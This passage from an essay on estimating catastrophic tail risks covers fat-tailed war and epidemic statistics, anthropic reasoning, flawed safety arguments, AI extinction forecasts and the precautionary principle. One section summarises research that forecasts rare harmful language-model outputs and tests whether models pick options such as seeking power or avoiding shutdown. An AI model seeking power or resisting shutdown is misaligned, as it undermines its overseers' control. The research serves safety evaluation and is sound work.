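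2. Replace each recorded toll Y with Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). For tolls far below H, Z is almost the same as Y, but as Y approaches H, Z grows without limit.
3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution from extreme value theory to the values of Z above a threshold.
4. Convert the fitted distribution back into death tolls, none of which can now exceed H, and calculate the mean.

The replacement barely changes the data, raising the Black Death's estimated 137.5 million deaths to 138.7 million. The replacement matters in the last step, where it determines how the fitted tail ends between the largest recorded toll and the whole population.

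### War deaths

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, included mass killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's, and scaled every toll to a world population of 7.2 billion. Above 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.59, or an α of about 0.63. The shadow mean above that threshold was 36.9 million deaths, 2.08 times the sample mean of 17.7 million.

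The ratio ranged from 2.88 with a threshold of 50,000 to 1.85 with a threshold of one million. If all these fits described the same tail, the ratio would hardly change, because the conflicts between the two thresholds add little to either mean. The ratio therefore depends strongly on where the analyst decides the tail begins.

Cirillo and Taleb also re-estimated ξ 100,000 times, each time removing up to 10 percent of the tail conflicts at random. The estimate stayed well above 1 in more than 99 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the recorded conflicts have a very fat tail, but it cannot show that the same tail continues beyond them.

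Their data also bear on the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that violence has declined. Conflicts with at least five million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, the probability of 60 years without one is e^(−60/93), or 52 percent. With scaled tolls, the average wait is 35 years and the probability is 18 percent. Neither probability is low enough to establish a decline, but Cirillo and Taleb accept that the data do not rule one out.

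*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower record of battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It reports a fitted tail exponent of 1.53 for the density, which is equivalent to 0.53 for P(X > x), the convention used here. The 0.53 is close to the 0.63 from the broader record, so a very fat tail does not depend on how one counts deaths or defines a conflict.

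Clauset and colleagues disagree with Cirillo and Taleb about whether all conflicts share one tail. They used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to calculate how much the fighting in each conflict grew or shrank from one year to the next. Tenfold and even hundredfold increases were about as common as equally large decreases, and models without such escalation did not produce wars as large as the real ones. But very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states remained at risk of growing. If that is right, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a single tail to kinds of conflict that have different extremes.

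However, the evidence for a limit on the size of civil wars comes from only 63 years, and the apparent limit may be a product of the small sample. Cirillo and Taleb's longer record includes two internal Chinese conflicts, the wars of the Three Kingdoms and the An Lushan rebellion, with estimated death tolls of 38 million and 13 million. Those estimates are weak (the An Lushan figure could be ten times too high), but they make it unsafe to assume that civil wars stay small.

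### Epidemic deaths

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (*Nature Physics*, 2020), Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. For the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimated ξ at 1.62, or α at about 0.62. They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for these 25, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. For all 72, they report a shadow mean of 7 million and a sample mean of 4.9 million.

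The shadow means appear to contain an error. The figure of 20.1 million uses a scale parameter that already accounts for the two-thirds of epidemics below the threshold, so it is roughly the mean for epidemics of all sizes. With the scale fitted to the large epidemics alone, the formula gives a mean of about 57 million for those epidemics and about 20 million overall. The method would then put the mean at four times the sample mean, not 1.4 times.

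The uncertainty is large in either case. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, and below 1 the mean would be finite even without a cap. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might bring ξ below 1. When they changed each death toll at random by up to 20 percent, ξ always stayed above 1. That test measures the effect of inaccurate tolls, which is much smaller than the effect of having only 25 large epidemics.

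Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, fitted a lognormal to the same data and found that it described all 72 epidemics well. A power law was adequate for the 21 largest, but when more were included, the lognormal fit significantly better. The power law's adequacy for the largest 21 is weak evidence for it, because samples Corral simulated from a lognormal showed the same pattern. The estimate of α also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds, as it would for a lognormal but generally not for a power law with α below 1.

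Epidemics would not be much less dangerous if their death tolls followed a lognormal distribution instead of a power law. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the average final toll is 21 million in the record and 109 million under Corral's lognormal (without a cap at the world population). Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In a simple contagion model where each infected person infects one other on average, the final toll has a power-law tail with α = 0.5. Countermeasures may push large epidemics toward this infection rate by reducing contagion until it barely sustains itself.

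The record is also incomplete. It has one epidemic between the years 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and eleven that began after 2007. Corral lists ten Spanish epidemics missing from the record, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of gaps by deleting up to seven events at random, but historians are more likely to have missed small epidemics than large ones, and random deletion does not reproduce that bias.

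Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a separate record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics. They found that intensity, meaning deaths per year as a fraction of the world population, had a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71. Intensity differs from total deaths, so this does not confirm the figure of 0.62, but both records have a very fat tail.

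The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, but simple counting assumes a constant probability. Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate, compared with once in 91 years at the rate around 1918. Their 95 percent range for the 400-year estimate is 332 to 489 years. This range accounts for errors in the historical records but not for the choice of distribution, so the real uncertainty is wider.

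### Where the shadow mean gets its answer

Estimating the shadow mean takes assumptions as well as data, which is consistent with Taleb's claim that nobody can read the tail from data. The data give only the tail's shape within the recorded range. The rest comes from assuming that the same shape continues beyond the record and ends in a particular way near the world population.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, tested the last assumption by changing only how the tail ends. He kept α at 0.62 and used a plain power law from 200,000 deaths upward.

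| How the tail ends | Mean toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Exponential decline on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 800 million deaths | 6.6 million |
| Sharp cutoff at the world population | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| All probability beyond the world population moved to that exact number | 29.9 million |

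The lowest figure is hard to defend, since the Black Death alone killed more than 80 million. But even a scale of 800 million gives a mean less than half the record's average of about 14 million, so a fitted mean can be lower than the sample mean. The transformation gives a high figure because it concentrates probability near the death of everyone on Earth. In the last row, which is close to the transformation, more than a third of the mean comes from a chance of about 1 in 700 that a large epidemic kills everyone, and nothing in the history of epidemics supports that number.

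More careful fitting cannot show which of these distributions is right. Most of them differ only above about a billion deaths, and by the counting formula, a sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1 percent chance of including one that large. The inverse problem therefore applies to Taleb's own method too, at least when it is used to estimate the mean.

Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that people assessing the risk should use other measures. The record does support some of these within the range of death tolls it covers. For example, 18 of the 72 epidemics killed at least a million people, which gives an estimate of one in four, with a typical sampling error of about a fifth of that value. The estimate itself is probably too high because so many small epidemics are missing from the record.

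## Estimating catastrophes that have never happened

Wars and epidemics have left records, but a catastrophe that has never happened, such as human extinction, provides no tail to fit and no largest event to extrapolate from. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes has stayed constant, the rule of three gives it an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000. For a new technology, ten years without a disaster limit the annual probability only to about 26 percent, and even that assumes the technology isn't changing.

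Taleb assumes fat tails by default, as he repeats in an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*. That assumption specifies the kind of distribution, but without data nobody can estimate its exponent or how often events occur.

### Records that only survivors can read

Nobody can find an event in the historical record that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

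In their example, each period has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. A period then has a 5 percent chance of an eruption that people survive and a 50 percent chance of no eruption. Survivors looking back will find eruptions in about 1 period in 11 (0.05/0.55). If they take that frequency as the probability, they will underestimate the true probability by a factor of 5.5.

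Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning ignores the fact that survival is evidence about the eruption rate. Suppose the survivors find 2 eruptions in 22 periods and compare two possible rates, one eruption in every two periods and one in every 11. Given that humanity survived, 2 eruptions are about 15 times as probable at the higher rate. But humanity's chance of surviving all 22 periods was 15 percent at the lower rate and only about 1 in 500,000 at the higher one. Together, humanity's survival and the eruption count favour the lower rate, which matches the observed frequency, by about 5,000 to 1.

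The disagreement is sharpest when every eruption is fatal. Ćirković and colleagues hold that people in that case should have no confidence in estimates based on history. Thomas compares the case to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which is good evidence that heads is improbable. He also argues that an observer on Mars, who could have watched an eruption end life on Earth, should reach the same estimate as a person on Earth, because both have the same information about past eruptions.

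Thomas concedes that one step is controversial, because some philosophers think people should also consider how many observers each hypothesis implies. On that view, even the estimated bias of a coin could depend on whether its tosses affect how many people exist. Thomas's position is more plausible, and if it is right, survivorship does not undermine the limit of 1 in 67,000. Even then, the limit applies only to natural hazards that have been present all along.

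### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Without a useful record, experts may calculate a risk from theory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) in connection with the safety of particle colliders. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

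P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The first term is then about 10^(−9) and the second is 10^(−6). The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

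Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how common flaws are. One analysis of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of them if all were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on their calculations. A collider safety report probably gets more checking than either, but it would need to be extraordinarily reliable for a figure like 10^(−40) to be meaningful.

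Nobody has comparable evidence about the risk if the argument fails. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total falls to about two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that this risk matters most, but doesn't give its value.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion could rise far more than it could fall. They don't consider safety arguments hopeless, because a second, independent argument helps. If each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the possible flaws then add only about one in a billion to the total probability. However, two arguments that share a theory are not independent and may fail together.

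The formula also applies to Taleb and Pilpel's fund, whose calculated chance of bankruptcy is one in a trillion. With the same two one-in-a-thousand figures, the true chance is about one in a million, the most the fund will tolerate. The fund therefore has no safety margin, even though the calculation is 99.9 percent likely to be sound.

### Estimates of extinction from AI

A possible flaw matters much less when the stated risk is already high, since it might raise an estimate of 10 percent only to 10.001 percent. Public estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction are often that high, but they come from personal judgment and vary widely. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10 to 20 percent.

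The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI existential risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their essay for AI as Normal Technology, compares AI with asteroids. No human has seen an asteroid impact cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physics helps them work out how large an impact would have to be to cause one. For AI, there is no similar series of small extinctions and no similar theory. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

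The remaining way to estimate these risks is by judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
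| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

The experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile, and few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it. This selection effect is plausible, but nobody knows how much it distorts the estimates.

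They also argue that track records cannot show who overestimates rare events. They calculate how many forecasts it would take to show that a perfect forecaster is better than one who is otherwise just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The two forecasters answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result is about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the *Brier score*, which averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes.

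These numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores almost equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions concern events with true probabilities below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough. Even fewer are needed to detect a forecaster who gives 1 percent to events with a true probability of one in a million, because if 300 independent events each had a 1 percent chance, at least one would happen 95 percent of the time. Overestimation is therefore detectable in principle, but AI extinction again lacks a reference class, which here would need a few hundred comparable events.

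### Why decisions still imply probabilities

The main reply to this kind of skepticism, made in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that people who must choose have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On expected cost alone, the measure is worth buying if the probability without it is above 1 in 1,000. A government that declines it because of cost is acting as if the probability is lower. The superforecasters' and experts' medians are both above this level, so their eightfold disagreement would not affect the decision.

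This calculation shows the assumption behind a decision, but not whether the assumption is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid part of the problem by choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also reject restrictions on AI development, saying that these would probably increase the risk. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

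The lack of a theory is also not evidence that a risk is small. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called it baseless to say that AI will probably surpass humans by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build smarter machines. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that this argument would dismiss the forecast of any invention whose workings people had not yet figured out, even though many such inventions arrived.

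Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that one advantage is accountability, since numerical forecasts reveal who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting AI milestones is useful, but they doubt that skill at it carries over to predicting extinction.

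### Whether forecasting skill carries over to rare events

Taleb has debated a similar question with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed the superforecasting program. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Tetlock separate yes-or-no predictions from open-ended exposures, as the four-quadrant map does. Before 1914, a few people foresaw a war among the European powers, but Taleb and Tetlock note that virtually nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million people.

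Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from outcomes above a threshold K into two parts. The first is K × P(X > K), which counts every such outcome as if it were exactly K, and the second is the extra loss beyond K. For a power law, the second part equals the first divided by α − 1, so it is half the first when α = 3 and nearly seven times the first when α = 1.15. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows that for thin tails the second part becomes negligible as K rises.

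If the shape of the tail stays the same, doubling the probability of a large loss doubles the expected loss. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that skill at forecasting the probability provides no information about the expected loss. They are right that the two can move in opposite directions, when large losses become rarer but much larger. The distinction between probability and expected loss matters for AI accidents that could kill ten people or ten million, but less for extinction, which does not vary in severity.

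We lack evidence that superforecasting methods work for events as rare as extinction. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that these methods produced Brier scores 25 to 70 percent lower (better) than those of competing groups on more than 400 questions, but the organizers had chosen questions with probabilities between about 10 and 90 percent. Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the methods on tail risks, and they expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer.

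Even with undiminished skill, most alarms about rare events would be false. On their rough figures, superforecasters who catch half of all real events also raise false alarms in 16 percent of cases where nothing happens, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. If half of the possible events occur, about three in four of the superforecasters' alarms are correct. If only one in a thousand occurs, about 1 in 320 of their alarms is correct, compared with 1 in 620 for ordinary forecasters. The superforecasters' alarms are still about twice as likely to be correct, but whether they justify action depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

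The two sides disagree about whether such improvements matter. Taleb and colleagues ask what anyone would do differently on learning that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea is 17 percent instead of 15. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a president would have done in the fall of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 percent to 10. A rise that large could justify much more preparation. But to provide such an update, forecasters would need skill at predicting events with a probability of around 1 percent, and nobody has shown that they have it.

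### Rare failures of a language model

Developers of AI systems can study some rare failures directly by running a model as many times as their budgets allow, but counting failures gives only a loose bound on how often they occur. If a model produces no harmful answers in 10,000 tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would allow about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

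Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer, which gives more information per test than recording only whether it did. They either calculate this probability from the model's output probabilities or estimate it by asking the same question many times. Their method has four steps.

1. Calculate this probability, p, for each test query.
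2. Convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to estimate the riskiest query in a much larger set.

The method borrows from extreme value theory. If p is the chance that the riskiest query in a set produces a harmful answer, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that factor is one half, and the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 9 million chance of producing a harmful answer. The riskiest in 1,000 then has a chance of about 1 in 3,000, the riskiest in 10,000 about 1 in 55, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 7. A developer who ran each of 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failures, and would have little idea that the riskiest query in 100,000 fails so often.

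Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models with generated queries, including requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the queries. They also forecast how often queries would exceed a level of risk that none had reached in testing. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the lognormal forecasts were off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

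They also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts again did much better than the lognormal. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

These results support the weak claim about tail probabilities over the strong one. The errors are large, but the forecasts are much better than having no forecast, and researchers can check them by running more queries. The checks covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 10,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, which assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the range checked.

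A change in how people use the model is a greater danger. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. Suppose that one in a thousand real queries is of a kind absent from the tests, and the model fails on 1 percent of those. A billion uses would then produce 10,000 failures that the fitted line could not predict. Attackers look for such queries, and ordinary users find new uses as models improve. Developers can reduce the problem by repeating the measurements on current queries while the model is in use, but this does not work for a catastrophe that has to happen before anyone can measure it.

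### Acting without a probability

For catastrophes of that kind, Taleb proposes a version of the precautionary principle. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose that anyone who wants to take an action that might severely harm the public must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They limit the principle to harm that spreads through a whole system and ends in irreversible ruin, such as extinction. For local or recoverable harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops but not apply the same rule to nuclear energy, because they consider its possible harm more limited and better understood.

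They give two reasons for treating ruin differently. Small risks accumulate, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin becomes a 63 percent chance after 10,000 exposures and a 95 percent chance after 30,000. They also count the harm of total ruin as infinite, so any nonzero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit.

The argument from accumulation is sound for risks that people keep taking. It doesn't show that a single exposure is unacceptable, and it fails if the risk falls quickly enough as people learn. The argument from infinite harm has a more serious problem, because it can rule out both available options. Suppose developing a technology carries a small risk of extinction but might also prevent extinction from another cause. Developing it and abandoning it then both have an infinite expected loss, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

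Tetlock and colleagues object that the principle lets anyone veto any technology by telling a frightening enough story about it, and they cite the Large Hadron Collider as an example. Taleb has conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous. Rejecting them requires judging that some catastrophes are too improbable to worry about, which is a rough probability estimate. Taleb, Read and colleagues make such a judgment when they treat some natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived them for billions of years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the worry about tiny probabilities does not apply to AI, since the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

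Taleb discussed AI as a financial risk in two Bloomberg interviews in 2026. In February, he called the rally in AI shares fragile and warned of bankruptcies among software companies, as The Asia Business Daily reports in *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. In October, he said that the pioneers of a new technology almost never profit from it, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026). Investors can act on these warnings by limiting how much they invest in AI companies. People who fear extinction from AI cannot limit their losses this way, so they have to make extinction less likely. To choose among ways of doing that, they need at least a rough idea of which would reduce the probability most.
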